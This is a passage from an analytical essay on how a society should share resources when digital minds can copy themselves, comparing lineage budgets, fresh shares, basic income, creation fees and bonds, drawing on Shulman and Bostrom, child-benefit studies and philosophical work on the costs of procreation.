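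The other founders are likely to respond with copies of their own. Against A's 86 minds, founder B would do best with a lineage of about 213, which would cut each mind's share to 3.3 units. A's best reply would be a lineage larger than B's, and any founder that had not yet copied itself would have lost almost all its income.

If all ten lineages copy, each settles at about 90 minds, or 900 in all, and each mind gets 1.11 units. Adding a 91st mind would raise a lineage's income by slightly less than the 1 unit needed to run that mind, and removing a mind would lower its income by slightly more than the 1 unit saved. Each lineage still draws 100 units, the same as its founder drew alone, but now uses 90 of them to run its minds, leaving 10 to divide among all 90.

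All ten founders would have been richer if none of them had copied. But any founder that broke an agreement not to copy would gain 80.8 units for its lineage from the first copy alone. A founder that doesn't copy also loses resources when the others do. If the other nine lineages have 90 members each, a founder without copies gets 1.23 units a year, whereas a lineage budget would still give it 100.

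More efficient computing would not help. If running a mind took only a tenth of a unit, the same reasoning would give 9,000 minds with 0.11 units each, and the lineages would still use 900 units to keep them running. More founders would make things worse, because each lineage would bear less of the dilution it causes. Ten lineages use nine tenths of the pool to run their minds, and a hundred would use ninety-nine hundredths.

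People can disagree about whether the 900 units are wasted, since they support 890 lives that would not otherwise exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that many moral views treat the creation of good new lives as valuable in itself. On such a view, 900 contented minds with very little might be better than ten rich ones. Other people agree with the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". They would say the ten founders lost nearly everything for the sake of minds that nobody had a duty to create. Either way, the 900 minds have little margin, because if the pool's yield fell by more than 10 percent, an equal share would no longer keep any of them running.

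The founders would lose less if the pool grew. They lose nothing from A's first copy if it raises the yield from 1,000 units to 1,100, adding as much to the pool as an average founder draws from it. This could happen if the pool consists of land rents, since more workers can push up the rent of the land they use. But those 100 units are more than the 90.9 the copy would receive from a pool that did not grow, and a copy made only to collect the payment would add nothing.

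### A basic income for everyone who can be copied

The best-known proposal that resembles a fresh share is universal basic income. Shulman and Bostrom use it to show that copying would cause trouble even for people who reject utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom assume only that the state shouldn't discriminate in its payments and that people are free to reproduce. Governments might introduce a tax-funded basic income if advanced AI puts humans out of work. If digital minds had at least as strong a claim to it as humans and multiplied quickly, the state would soon run out of money.

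How this happens depends on what the state has promised. If it guarantees each mind a fixed amount, new copies don't dilute anyone's share, and a lineage always gains by making another. Suppose every mind is entitled to 100 units and costs 1 unit to run. Each copy then brings its lineage a net 99 units, whether it is the first or the thousandth. The pool of 1,000 units can pay only ten claimants. If A's lineage doubled every day, the money would last six days if taxes raised ten times as much, and nine days if they raised a hundred times as much.

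The state could instead pay everyone an equal part of whatever it can afford. Shulman and Bostrom expect such a stipend to fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. Suppose founder J is a human who can't live on less than 20 units a year. A's 41st copy would bring the equal share down to 19.6, too little for J, but A's lineage would still have a reason to make 44 more copies.

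Shulman and Bostrom also consider a stipend that varies between recipients in proportion to the benefit each unit brings. That would be worse for J, because the 20 units that keep J alive for a year would keep 20 digital minds running, and an official who wanted to buy as much life as possible would pay for the digital minds. In their version, the state would give a digital mind a year of life when the same money might have given a human one more day.

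A commentary written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, disputes that non-discrimination requires equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against everyone else. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, the state could probably pay humans more without treating digital minds as inferior.

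This reply works as long as the pool can meet everyone's needs. With 95 minds in the example, the state could pay J 20 units and the 94 digital minds 10.4 each, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. But need-based payments don't remove the reward for copying, because each copy also has needs and still takes only 1 unit to run. At 980 digital minds, running them and paying J 20 units would use up the entire pool. With one more copy, the state would have to choose between J and some of the digital minds, and it could no longer decide by need because either choice would leave somebody without enough to survive.

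Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society could avoid this only by favouring humans over digital minds whose needs may be greater, by restricting how much digital minds reproduce, or by combining the two. They recognise that such restrictions would violate reproductive liberty if applied to present-day humans. A basic income for humans would also need limits on reproduction if the population grew for long enough. But digital copies could use up the money within days, so they think a society with digital minds would have to regulate reproduction in the short run. A shortage of hardware could delay this, although the payments would provide money for more hardware.

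### The claim of those who arrive later

The reason to want fresh shares despite this is that the founders did nothing to deserve the sunlight or minerals that the pool draws on, and were simply there first. In *Efficient and Just Implementation of Equal Rights to Natural Opportunities*, the economist Nicolaus Tideman works out what would follow if all people, in every generation, had equal rights to what nature offers. Landowners would pay the community the rent that their land would fetch in its natural state. Holders of mineral, water, fishing and radio spectrum rights would pay in the same way, and the community would share the proceeds among everyone alive.

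As a result, the price of unimproved land would fall to about zero. The price is high now because the owner can charge all later arrivals for access. If every future child were born with a claim to part of the rent, owning land would be worth much less, and children "would not need to buy their way into the world", as Tideman puts it. A copy that has to live on part of its originator's budget is like a child who does have to buy its way in. With fresh shares, each member of a lineage of 64 would have 13.7 units, the same as each of the nine other founders, instead of 1.56.

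The argument is in one respect stronger for digital minds than for humans, because founders who are software might never die. In Tideman's scheme, a person's rights to land end at death, so each generation gets its turn. Without fresh shares or some other transfer of wealth to newcomers, the nine founders who happened to be there at the start could keep drawing 90 percent of the pool forever, and later minds could not expect to inherit from them.

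Tideman excludes human talent and whatever people produce by their own effort from what is shared equally, and he gives the extra value that a city adds to its land to that city's residents. Equal rights to nature would therefore support fresh shares in sunlight or mineral deposits, but not a copy's claim to a basic income paid out of taxes on other people's work. That income would require a different justification, such as need. The argument also assumes that each copy is a new person rather than the same person as its originator.

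Tideman himself would charge a fast-growing nation for any net cost of its population growth. He would weigh the dilution it causes against the benefits of a larger world, such as more books, software and inventions. The children would keep their full shares, and the nation would pay because it could influence how many of them there were.

If newcomers have full claims, existing people have a motive to stop them from being created. B loses about 9 units for every copy A makes at the beginning, so B has good reason to support a ban. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating beings with greater moral claims than humans partly because humans would then owe them so much. They add that such reasons apply before the new minds exist. Once the copies exist, their interests count whether or not it was wise to make them. So a society could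 have a strong reason to prevent a thousand copies and, if it failed, a strong reason to support them.

Someone could still create copies before the authorities notice. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law may sometimes treat two beings of equal moral status differently for practical reasons. They mention limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. Cutting off these copies' income would also discourage the makers, but the copies would stop running.

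### Payments for each child

Many governments already pay parents for every child. These payments resemble a fresh share because taxpayers in general fund them and each new child brings a new payment. If the payments lead people to have more children, the effect should show up in birth records.

One-off payments at birth seem to increase the number of births. The review *Reversing fertility decline in Japan with foreign pro-natalist policies, 1990–2035* reports that births rose by 12.8 percent after Australia introduced such a payment in 2004. Spain paid €2,500 per birth from 2007 to 2010. Births there rose by 4.7 percent, then fell by 5.7 percent after the government cancelled the scheme.

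Britain provides the clearest test of taking a payment away. Until 2017, low-income families received the same amount for each child. The government then stopped paying for children born on or after 6 April that year if the family already had two or more, with exceptions for twins, adopted children and a few other cases. It defended the "two-child limit" partly by arguing that families on benefits should face the same financial choices about children as families who live on their earnings. Parents affected by the limit received about £2,845 a year less for a third child than they would have before.

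Reader, Portes and Patrick (2022), in *Does Cutting Child Benefits Reduce Fertility in Larger Families?*, used records of almost 3.4 million births in England and Wales between 2015 and 2019. Births were falling anyway, so to separate the limit's effect from that decline, they compared the change in births among low-income women with at least two children with the change among better-off women with at least two. They then subtracted the same comparison for women with one child or none, whom the limit did not affect. They defined low income by the parents' occupations rather than by receipt of benefits, which depends partly on how many children a family has.

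On this measure, the limit reduced the yearly chance that a low-income mother of two or more would have another child by about 0.36 percentage points, or roughly 5 percent. Reader and colleagues had expected a much larger fall. If British families had responded to financial incentives as strongly as a French study estimated that families there did, the fall would have been more than 7 points. The journal article that followed under the same title, Reader, Portes and Patrick (2025), added a comparison of births on either side of the cutoff date and concluded that there was "little to no decline", so the limit had mostly made poor families poorer.

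The three researchers offer some explanations in a research brief for the Cato Institute. Many parents may not have known about the limit, and parents of large families may already have firm views on how many children they want. People may also react less to losing a benefit than to gaining one. Births in Spain fell at least as much when the payment ended as they had risen when it began, which is evidence against that last explanation, though a single cheque at birth is easier to notice than a rule about later benefits.

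American evidence is similar to the British evidence. After the welfare reforms of the 1990s, several states introduced family caps, which denied extra support to any child born after its parents had claimed benefits. The four studies that Reader and colleagues cite broadly found no effect on births. Unlike the British limit, the caps depended on when a child was born, not on how many siblings it had, and they came with work requirements that might have had their own effects.

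The two-child limit ended on 6 April 2026, according to Jacobs's *Two-child benefit cap comes to an end*. By September an MP was asking how many children in her constituency had benefited (UK Parliament, *House of Commons written question 28551*, 2026). Nobody can tell yet whether births will rise.

Britain still caps the total benefits a household may receive, at £22,020 a year for most families outside London. The Independent's *50,000 families to gain nothing after two child benefit cap* reports that ending the two-child limit gives 560,000 families an average of £5,310 more, but that about 50,000 affected families gain nothing because they have already reached the household cap. Each child therefore brings a fresh share only until the household reaches the cap, after which the family has a fixed budget.

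A society of digital minds might adopt this compromise, but it works only while most lineages stay small. If no lineage may draw more than 200 units and only A makes copies, A reaches the cap with its second copy and has no reason to make more. The other founders keep 88.9 units each. If all ten lineages make copies, they can receive no more than 100 units each on average, so nobody reaches the cap and the race continues to 900 minds, as it would without a cap. The cap would have to be 100 units to stop the race, which would make it a lineage budget.

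### A dividend for every Alaskan

Alaska's Permanent Fund comes even closer to the founders' pool. It invests part of the state's oil royalties and since 1982 has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. The state first wanted to pay longer-term residents more, but ended up paying everyone the same. Children qualify too, so each baby brings its family another dividend and makes everyone else's slightly smaller.

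Singh et al. know of only two evaluations in the United States of whether universal payments affect births, and both concern this dividend. In one, *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, Cowan and Douds (2022) point out that most earlier research looked at the introduction of benefits for poor families, which can show only what happens when a policy is present or absent. The Alaskan payment goes to rich and poor alike, and its size changes every year. Jilani's *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?* summarises their result as a rise in births once the payments reach a certain level.

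Such a rise doesn't prove that Alaskans have children in order to collect dividends. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women*, a study of an experiment in Finland, separates the effect of having more money from the effect of being paid for a particular choice. The Alaskan dividend combines the two. A couple may have a baby because their own dividends have made them better off, and might have done so even if babies received nothing. Britain's two-child limit isolates the second effect much better, because it changed only the payment for a third child and not the payments for the first two. The second effect is the one that matters for copying, and the British evidence suggests that it is weak among parents.

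### Why copies would respond more than parents

British parents' weak response doesn't show that copiers would respond weakly too. The parents lost about £2,845 a year in benefits for a third child, but the child would have cost them far more in food, housing, childcare and lost earnings, and would also have required a pregnancy and many years of work. Parents who have a third child even with the benefit must want one for other reasons, so removing it changes the decision of only the few who were nearly undecided.

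Founder A is in the opposite position. Its first copy adds 81.8 units to the lineage's income and costs 1 to run. If a copy cost its maker 150 units a year, A would lose 68.2 by making one. Under fresh shares, only founders who wanted copies anyway would then make them, and they would behave much like parents. With a cost of 5 units, a lone copier would stop at 32 copies instead of 85. The human studies measure how people react when a payment covers part of the cost of a new person. Nobody has been able to observe what people do when it covers the cost dozens of times over.

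Parents also have to consider how well they can bring up each child. A family with more money may spend it on the children it already has. A study that Reader and colleagues discuss found that mainly better-off families responded to a large payment for newborns in Quebec. A copy needs no upbringing and can apply for its share on the day it is made. Ignorance of the rules would not hold back copying for long either, since a firm that could earn hundreds of units from a payment scheme would read the conditions carefully.

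Averages can also mislead here. Reader and colleagues report a small change in births among more than a million women. A few families with unusually strong reactions would make little difference to that total, because no family can have a thousand children. In the founders' example, nine of the ten could have no interest in copying, so a survey would find almost no response to the payment, but the tenth could still reduce everyone's share to 10.5 units.

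Human behaviour may become a better guide when the pool is nearly used up. At 900 minds, each share is only 11 percent above the running cost, so a maker that felt responsible for its copies, or found them a nuisance, might decide against making another. By then the founders would already have lost almost all of their income.

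## Whether the creator or everyone owes a copy its share

When founder A makes a copy, a lineage budget requires A and the copy to divide A's share, while giving the copy a fresh share reduces the shares of all ten founders. Philosophers have debated a similar question about children for decades. Parents who decide to have a child create a new claim on resources, and somebody must give up what the child receives. Some philosophers think the parents should, because they made the decision, while others think everyone should.

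Olsaretti's *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children* divides the costs of a child into two parts. The costs of care are the food, teaching and adult time needed to raise the child. The costs of added members are what everyone else must give up later because the child becomes another adult with a claim to a fair share. A copy starts out as an adult and needs almost no care, so the dispute over copies is almost entirely about the costs of added members.

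### The creator's choice

According to *Parental justice* (2025), the debate usually starts from the view that people who choose to become parents are presumptively responsible for what their children cost. Elford, in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (2023), quotes the best-known statement of this view, from Eric Rakowski's *Equal Justice* (1991). Rakowski writes that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Particular people bring them into the world, and he asks what right two people have to make everyone else settle for less after resources have been divided justly.

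Paula Casal and Andrew Williams reach a similar conclusion from Ronald Dworkin's theory of equal resources. Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people who divide up an island by auction, using clamshells as money. Each price reflects how much the others wanted the item, so people with expensive tastes get fewer things. Casal and Williams think that parents should be free to enlarge their families, but that the child's share should ideally come only from the parents' share. For copies, this amounts to a lineage budget. If founder B spends 50 units a year on a telescope, nobody else has to contribute, and the same would apply if founder A spent 50 on a copy of itself.

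Unlike a telescope, a copy has claims of its own. In *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne (2002) argues that a child has the same rights to equality as anyone else, so the procreators, rather than the child or everyone else, should bear the cost of the child's arrival. He and Hillel Steiner, with whom he has written on justice between generations, are left-libertarians. They believe that people own themselves but that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way. Vallentyne supports his conclusion with a case very close to copying. If everyone had to pay, somebody could create "millions through cloning" whose lives were barely worth living, and the duty to help them would impoverish everybody.

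Taken strictly, this requires more of A than a lineage budget does. Suppose the copy must receive an equal share and A alone must make up what the others lose. Dividing the pool among eleven minds gives each of them 90.9 units. A then gives the nine other founders 9.1 units each to bring them back to 100, which leaves the copy with 90.9 and A with 9.1. A second copy would lower the equal share to 83.3, and the others would need a total of 150 units to make up their losses, more than A has. Without other income, A could make only one copy, whereas a lineage budget would let it make 99. Vallentyne sees no injustice in poverty that people bring on themselves after an equal start, so A would have no complaint.

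### The newcomer's claim

The argument for sharing the cost also rests partly on what the newcomer is owed. In *Equal Opportunity and Inheritance Taxation*, Alstott imagines a spaceship landing on a remote planet, where the passengers have to divide what they find. Each should get an equal part, because this respects them all equally. Alstott cites Bruce Ackerman's *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) for the broader principle that everyone should begin life with a fair and equal share of society's resources. She would have the state pay everyone a public inheritance. She would also tax gifts from parents and other close relatives but not from friends, because people choose their friends, while their family's wealth is a matter of luck.

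A lineage budget makes a copy's income depend on this kind of luck. If founder B makes its first copy, the two have 50 units each. If a member of A's lineage of 64 copies copies itself and gives the new copy half its portion, the two have 0.78 units each, which is too little to keep running. The two new copies may be equally capable, and neither chose its maker. Vallentyne raises a similar objection to any rule that requires parents to give their children as much as they can afford, because the children of rich parents would have more valuable rights than the children of poor ones.

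However, equal starts are harder to provide for copies than for children. Alstott describes each person as entitled to an equal part of the resources available for their generation. Digital minds that never die have no generations, and a new copy has as good a claim as one made hours earlier. Society would have to divide the resources again for every newcomer, which would bring back the race to copy.

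### The benefits of newcomers

Olsaretti also argues for sharing costs on grounds of fairness to parents. Grown children's work helps pay for public pensions, including those of people who never had children. If everyone benefits from what children go on to produce, it may be only fair for everyone to share the costs of having and raising them.

This rests on the principle of fair play, that people who gain from the efforts of others should do their part. A common objection is that nobody should be able to impose a benefit on people and then demand a contribution for it. Casal and Williams add that producers can ask for contributions only if producing the benefit left them worse off overall, and parents do not generally think their children have done so. Tomlin, in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?* (2015), answers them with the example of a town of a hundred people. Ten residents each give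 up 10 units to defend it, and every resident gains 11. The ten are each 1 unit better off, but they can still complain that the other ninety gained 11 units without doing anything.

Fair play gives the maker of a copy a much weaker claim on others. Parents spend years bringing up a child, but making a copy takes almost no effort, so others owe its maker little in return. In the founders' example, the copy doesn't add to the pool either. If a tax on its wages brought in 20 units a year, the lineage might have a claim to some of that, but hardly to a new share more than four times as large.

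*What Do We Owe to Poor Families?* (2014) suggests a reason to help parents even if their children leave everyone else worse off. Each generation may have a collective duty to produce the next one, in which case parents are doing a job that belongs to everyone. This makes sense for humans, who would otherwise die out. A society of digital minds that do not age could welcome newcomers but would not need them as replacements.

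### How large the cost is

Olsaretti objects that Rakowski assumes what he needs to prove. Rakowski says that parents force others to accept less than their fair share, but the size of a fair share depends on who has to provide for newcomers. If everyone does, a fair share was 100 units among ten minds and is 90.9 among eleven, so no founder has received less than its fair share.

Thoma (2012) observes that many of the costs of children arise from the children's own rights to equality. Nearly all the cost of a copy arises this way. A's first copy uses only 1 unit a year to run, but the other founders lose 9.1 units each because the rules entitle the copy to 90.9. A is responsible for adding a claimant, but the society that wrote the rules is responsible for the size of the claim.

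Elford recounts an example of Olsaretti's in which a motorcyclist rides recklessly and crashes. Even if we agree that she should bear the consequences of her choice, we need a further principle to decide what those consequences should be. We could leave her at the roadside, or take her to hospital and charge her for the treatment, and passers-by might even claim the right to take her motorcycle. Similarly, the fact that A chose to copy itself does not settle whether A should pay the copy's running cost, half of its own income or a full equal share.

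Defenders of the creator-pays view can reply that the motorcyclist mainly hurt herself, while the other founders lose income because of A's choice. Many egalitarians think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Elford answers with the example of two neighbours, one who likes jazz and one who likes country music. If only the jazz fan plays her music, her neighbour is worse off, but Elford thinks the neighbour has no complaint of unfairness because she could have played her own. Likewise, people who help to pay for other people's children are not treated unfairly if they had an equal opportunity to have children themselves. There may be other reasons why parents should pay, but they need a separate argument.

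Elford's reply assumes equal opportunity, which he admits is far from the case in the real world. Opportunity would also be unequal in any society that contained both humans and digital minds. Founder J, the human, can't make copies, and any child of J's would need far more than 1 unit a year. So if A's copies push J's share below what J needs to live, Elford can't reply that J could have done the same. If all ten founders could copy themselves, Elford's condition would hold, and the race to 900 minds would not be unfair in his sense. Those who lost out would have to object on other grounds, such as a right not to lose nearly everything through someone else's choice.

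Elford also denies that sharing the costs of children gives parents an unfairly large part of society's resources, because the children receive them. That may not be true of copies. If A controls how its copy spends its income, or if a firm charges its copies high rents, giving a copy a fresh share enriches the maker at the other founders' expense. In those cases, Dworkin's objection to expensive tastes applies much better to copying than to having children.

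### Charging the copy

Tomlin proposes that children should repay part of the cost of their upbringing once they are adults, because they benefit most from it. He allows a charge for a benefit that someone never agreed to if it was essential to an acceptable life, the recipient could not be asked, and it was not reasonable to wait until they could. He imagines people trapped in a machine, as in *The Matrix*. After their release, it would be reasonable to ask them to help pay for the rescue, but not to charge them for a haircut that a passing hairdresser gave them while they were trapped.

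A copy meets these conditions only for a moment. Once it is running, others can ask which services it wants and what it will pay for them. At 1 unit a year, its first full day costs less than 0.003 units, so it has almost no upbringing costs to repay.

A's own upbringing is a harder case. Suppose society spent 500 units on educating A and expects A to repay them. Every copy benefits from the same education, but if each one owed 500 units, society would recover its money many times over. It makes more sense for the lineage to owe 500 units in total. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances may hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, such as rights in the same intellectual property. If a lineage shares A's debts, it seems natural for it to share A's savings too. But it doesn't follow that the lineage should share one claim to sunlight or minerals, which A never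 earned.

Tomlin's proposal also assumes that parents do not harm their children by creating them. In his examples, Bart should pay for Lisa's treatment if he knocks her unconscious. If he instead dives into a dangerous river to save her from drowning, he does not have to pay for the treatment she needs afterwards, even though she needs it only because he saved her. Tomlin thinks creation is unlike either case, but most people would say ordinary parents are more like the rescuer. A firm that creates a mind to suffer at work is much more like the attacker, and could not reasonably ask the copy to pay.

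### What the copy remembers agreeing to

Unlike a child, a copy can remember consenting to its own creation. Suppose that before copying itself, A signs an agreement that the copy will live on 10 units of A's budget and never ask the other founders for more. The copy will clearly remember signing it.

Bostrom and Shulman give a reason to hold the copy to this agreement. We hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and a new copy may resemble A more closely than a middle-aged person resembles the student who took out a loan. But the person who repays the loan also spent the money, whereas under A's agreement, A keeps 90 units and the copy takes on the restriction. The comparison works better if the agreement treats them alike, for example by giving each 50 units.

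Remembering the agreement can't be enough to create an obligation. A firm could edit a false memory of signing into a copy's stored state, and the memory would feel real to the copy even though it had agreed to nothing. We have to know how the copy is related to the mind that signed. If the copy is the original running in a second place, it did sign. If it is a new person, the original signed for somebody else, and parents usually can't sign away what others owe their children.

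Holding A to the agreement is easier to justify than holding the copy to it. A is still the mind that signed, whatever the copy is, so if A promised the copy 50 units and gives it 10, A has broken a promise. Vallentyne holds that procreators must honour any commitments they made about a child's prospects. A society could therefore enforce the terms that protect the copy without deciding whether the copy is A, but it would need a further argument to enforce the terms that restrict the copy.

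The copy's memory is still evidence of what it would accept. On its first day it has the same values that led A to sign, so if A was sincere and well informed, the copy will probably think the terms are fair. But its views may change as its life diverges from A's, and a digital mind could run for centuries. Even a human who freely signs a contract at twenty may have good reason to reopen it at sixty.

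Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may fail to protect even AIs as capable as adult humans, especially if somebody has engineered their consent. Copying makes this worse, because if only one worker in a million would accept certain terms, an employer of humans can fill few jobs on those terms, but an employer of digital minds could fill every job with copies of that worker. Bostrom and Shulman also think we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

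A society could ask each copy to confirm the agreement after it wakes up, but this would help only if the copy could safely refuse. If A would switch the copy off for refusing, its agreement would be very weak evidence that it consented freely.

### When somebody else makes the copy

Vallentyne assigns special duties to whoever is ultimately responsible for bringing a child into existence, which may include fertility doctors, surrogate mothers and the people who arranged for the birth. In his view, people who are cloned against their will have no special duties to the clone. By the same reasoning, whoever decided to make a copy of a digital mind should provide its share, and that may not be the originator.

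If A's employer makes 90 copies of A without asking, fresh shares would cost the ten founders 900 units a year between them. "The employer should pay" could mean several things:

| What the employer must provide | Yearly bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy's running cost | 90 units | Founders keep 100 units each and copies have 1 |
| What the copies would draw from the pool | 900 units | Founders keep 100 units each and copies have 10 |
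| A share equal to a founder's for each copy | 9,000 units | All hundred minds have 100 units |

If each copy earned the employer 8 units a year, or 720 in all, making the copies would be worthwhile only if the employer had to pay nothing beyond their running cost. Vallentyne's view that newcomers should not bear the cost of their arrival suggests that the employer should pay the most. Casal and Williams's principle protects the founders but doesn't determine how much the copies should get.

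Employers have a weaker case than parents for asking others to share the cost, because an employer can sell what its copies produce, while a parent can't charge everyone who later benefits from a child's work. Customers may get some of the benefit through lower prices, but they do not normally owe a company part of its wage bill.

Responsibility is less clear if an employer orders a thousand copies and a compliant A makes them itself. Vallentyne's definition could make both responsible, since he allows that people who arrange a birth may count as procreators. Otherwise, employers could easily avoid responsibility by having the originator start the program.

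If a thief makes the copies, A is a victim too. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a lineage may earn its living from intellectual property in its members' minds, and that pirating such minds can amount to kidnapping. A lineage budget would harm A again, because sharing it with 49 stolen copies would leave A with 2 units a year instead of 100.

The thief should pay, but may have disappeared or have no money. Tomlin distinguishes the person who has the first duty to pay from others, such as the state, who must pay if that person fails to. If the pool gave the copies fresh shares, each of the 59 minds would have 16.9 units. If it paid only the copies' running costs, each founder would lose 4.9 units. A might owe more than the other founders if it left its stored state unprotected, since Rakowski holds even careless parents responsible. Vallentyne leaves open whether people should answer for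 everything they cause or only for what they could have foreseen.

### Equal status and unequal shares

A copy with 50 units may ask why founder B has 100 when the two have the same abilities and the same kinds of experience. Under Shulman and Bostrom's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, B can't answer that the copy counts for less because it was made by copying. A companion principle rules out answering that a mind counts for less because of what it is made of. But Shulman and Bostrom list several grounds on which a society may treat beings of equal status differently.

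Unequal treatment can be right when two beings have different interests at stake. For example, it can be right to give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient instead of an older one, because the younger patient will benefit more. But B and the copy have the same needs, so this does not explain why B should have twice as much.

Special relationships can also matter, since parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's. Such a relationship is a good reason for A to help the copy before B does, but it does not show that B owes the copy nothing. A promise can also justify different treatment, but A's promise limits the copy's claims only if A could make it on the copy's behalf.

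The most promising argument against giving each copy its own share is that easily copied minds may need different rules of reproduction. The other founders can say that they have nothing against the copy but would be ruined if every copy received one. This is a strong argument for limiting how many copies A makes, but a weaker one for giving an existing copy a low income, because the copy did not decide to make itself. A low income would also deter A only if A cares about how the copy lives, and it would not deter a thief at all.

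If a lineage budget applies to everyone, it more easily passes Shulman and Bostrom's test of what we would accept for humans. Founder J would then have to support any children out of J's own 100 units, enough for J and four children at 20 units each. A society that gave every human child a fresh share but made copies live on their originators' budgets would have to justify the difference. It could point to the speed of copying, but a rule based on speed should also cover humans who could produce a baby every few minutes, and it should exempt a digital mind that makes one copy in thirty years.

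### The minimum for a copy that already exists

People who disagree about equal shares can still agree that a running copy must have some minimum. Tomlin assumes that children must receive what they need for a minimally decent life, and asks only who should pay for it. Someone can accept Rakowski's argument about storks and still think that a neighbour's child must not be left to starve if its parents don't feed it. Most of us would take even the reckless motorcyclist to hospital, and a copy has a stronger claim to help because it is not to blame for its existence.

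It is less clear how high the minimum should be. Vallentyne holds that procreators' only special duty to their child is to ensure that, when it first counts morally, its prospects are not worse than no life at all. If they are worse, the procreators must compensate the child. He rejects a higher standard because it could forbid creating someone whose life would be worth living, and he doesn't see how parents could owe this to a person who would then never exist. The child can claim more as a matter of equality, but that claim is against everyone.

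Bostrom and Shulman set a higher standard. They want rules on AI reproduction to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives, whether because of how others treat them or how they are made. They also say that AIs able to judge their own creation should be designed and treated so that they are likely to approve of having been created.

Either standard could require more than the running cost. A copy with 1 unit a year can keep running, but it may have to work all the time and have nothing left for a backup. If an adequate life costs 3 units a year, A's lineage budget could support 33 minds instead of 100.

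Vallentyne's objection to a higher minimum is most convincing when the maker has no more to give. If A's employer has only 2 units for a copy, a minimum of 3 prevents a life that might have been worth living. If the employer could give 3 but would rather keep the third unit, the minimum may just make it give 3. Other people also have an interest in the rule, because they may have to make up the difference later.

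If everyone guarantees the minimum, a maker can still abandon its copies and leave the pool to support them. Each abandoned copy would take 3 units from the pool, compared with 90.9 for A's first copy under fresh shares, but even then the whole pool could support only 333 minds. This is one reason to require the maker to provide an endowment before creating a copy.

In a shortage, society could pause copies instead of letting them die, storing their states and running them again later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing the states of some early AIs so that society can compensate them once it is safe to do so. A paused copy feels nothing and costs very little to keep, so pausing may be better than running it in misery. But it can't complain if others forget it, and pausing may amount to ending it unless somebody has both the duty and the money to restart it.

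## Creation fees, bonds and permits

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two ways for a society to limit births if people could have a baby every few minutes. Before having children, would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, or the government might issue a limited number of reproductive permits. Either rule could also apply to digital minds that copy themselves.

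A bond and a quota solve different problems. Someone who made a baby every five minutes would have 288 in a day. A bond would ensure that each of them had something to live on, which would protect a welfare system that pays only people in need. It would not protect a basic income, because all 288 could claim the payment however well their parents had provided for them. A bond also wouldn't limit how many babies a rich enough parent could have. A quota would, but it wouldn't ensure that they had food or housing.

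### What each payment is for

The maker of a copy could owe something to the people whose shares shrink, to the copy, or to both. A creation fee goes to the pool and makes up for dilution. An endowment goes to the copy, which keeps it. A bond is a deposit that a trustee spends only if the copy runs out of money, and otherwise returns to the maker.

Whether the maker owes a fee depends on whether the copy has a claim on the pool. Tideman makes this point about children in *Each Child's Rights*. If a child has a right only to what its own work produces, more children may lower wages, but buyers of labour gain what sellers lose. If everyone has an equal right to land and minerals, each additional child leaves less for everyone born earlier. So if A's copy had no share of the pool, A would owe the other founders nothing, and the only question would be how the copy would get what it needs to live.

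If savings earn 5 percent a year, an endowment of 20 units would cover the copy's running cost of 1 unit a year forever. If an adequate life costs 3 units a year, the endowment would have to be 60 units. A has 99 units a year left after its own running cost, so it could save that endowment in a little over seven months.

A bond of 60 units would cost A less, because A gets it back if the copy never needs it. However, somebody has to decide when to return it. Parents can usually stop supporting their children once they grow up, but a copy is an adult on its first day and might run out of money two centuries later. The trustee could return the bond once the copy had saved 60 units of its own. The right size depends on interest rates. At 2 percent, a copy that drew 3 units a year would use up its 60 units in about 26 years.

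Insurance could cost less, but the insurer could run out of money because copies are likely to need help at the same time. If one copy in six ever needed help, an insurer could collect 10 units for each copy instead of 60. But if the wages of digital minds fell to 1 unit a year, every copy would need another 2 units a year to reach an adequate life, and the insurer's money would run out in about six years.

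### The fee that leaves no gain

Under fresh shares, A's first copy brings its lineage 81.8 more units a year, taken from the shares of the nine other founders. If A paid them that amount every year, they would be back at 100 each, and A's lineage would be back at 100 in total, with two minds to run instead of one.

A payment of 80.8 units would already remove the profit, since the copy also costs 1 unit to run. To settle the whole debt at once, A would have to pay 81.8/0.05, or about 1,636 units, the sum that earns 81.8 a year at 5 percent.

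The loss shrinks with each further copy. When A is the only copier, its second copy costs the others an additional 68.2 units a year and its tenth only 23.7. Working out each bill in this way would become complicated once several founders were making copies. It is easier to have the maker of every copy pay a yearly fee F into the pool, and then divide everything in the pool equally. With M minds in all, N of them founders, each mind receives

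(R + F(M − N))/M.

If F equals R/N, a founder's original share, this comes to R/N however many copies there are. In the founders' example, the fee is 100 units a year for each copy, which is more than 81.8, but part of the payment returns to A's lineage through the pool. With one copy, the pool has 1,100 units, so each of the eleven minds receives 100. A's lineage draws 200 and pays 100, which leaves it with the 100 that A had alone.

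A lower fee protects the other founders only in part. A lineage of n minds pays for n − 1 copies, so after fees it has

F + n(R − NF)/M.

With a fee of F, each lineage keeps F units as a lineage budget, whatever anyone else does, and all the minds divide the rest of the pool equally as fresh shares. The whole pool goes out as fresh shares when there is no fee and through lineage budgets when the fee is 100. A fee of 90 produces the same incomes as distributing nine tenths through lineage budgets and dividing the last tenth equally among all minds.

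| Yearly fee for each copy | Copies made if only A copies | What each other founder then has | Total minds if all ten lineages copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 10.5 | 900 |
| 50 | 57 | 57.5 | 450 |
| 90 | 20 | 93.3 | 90 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

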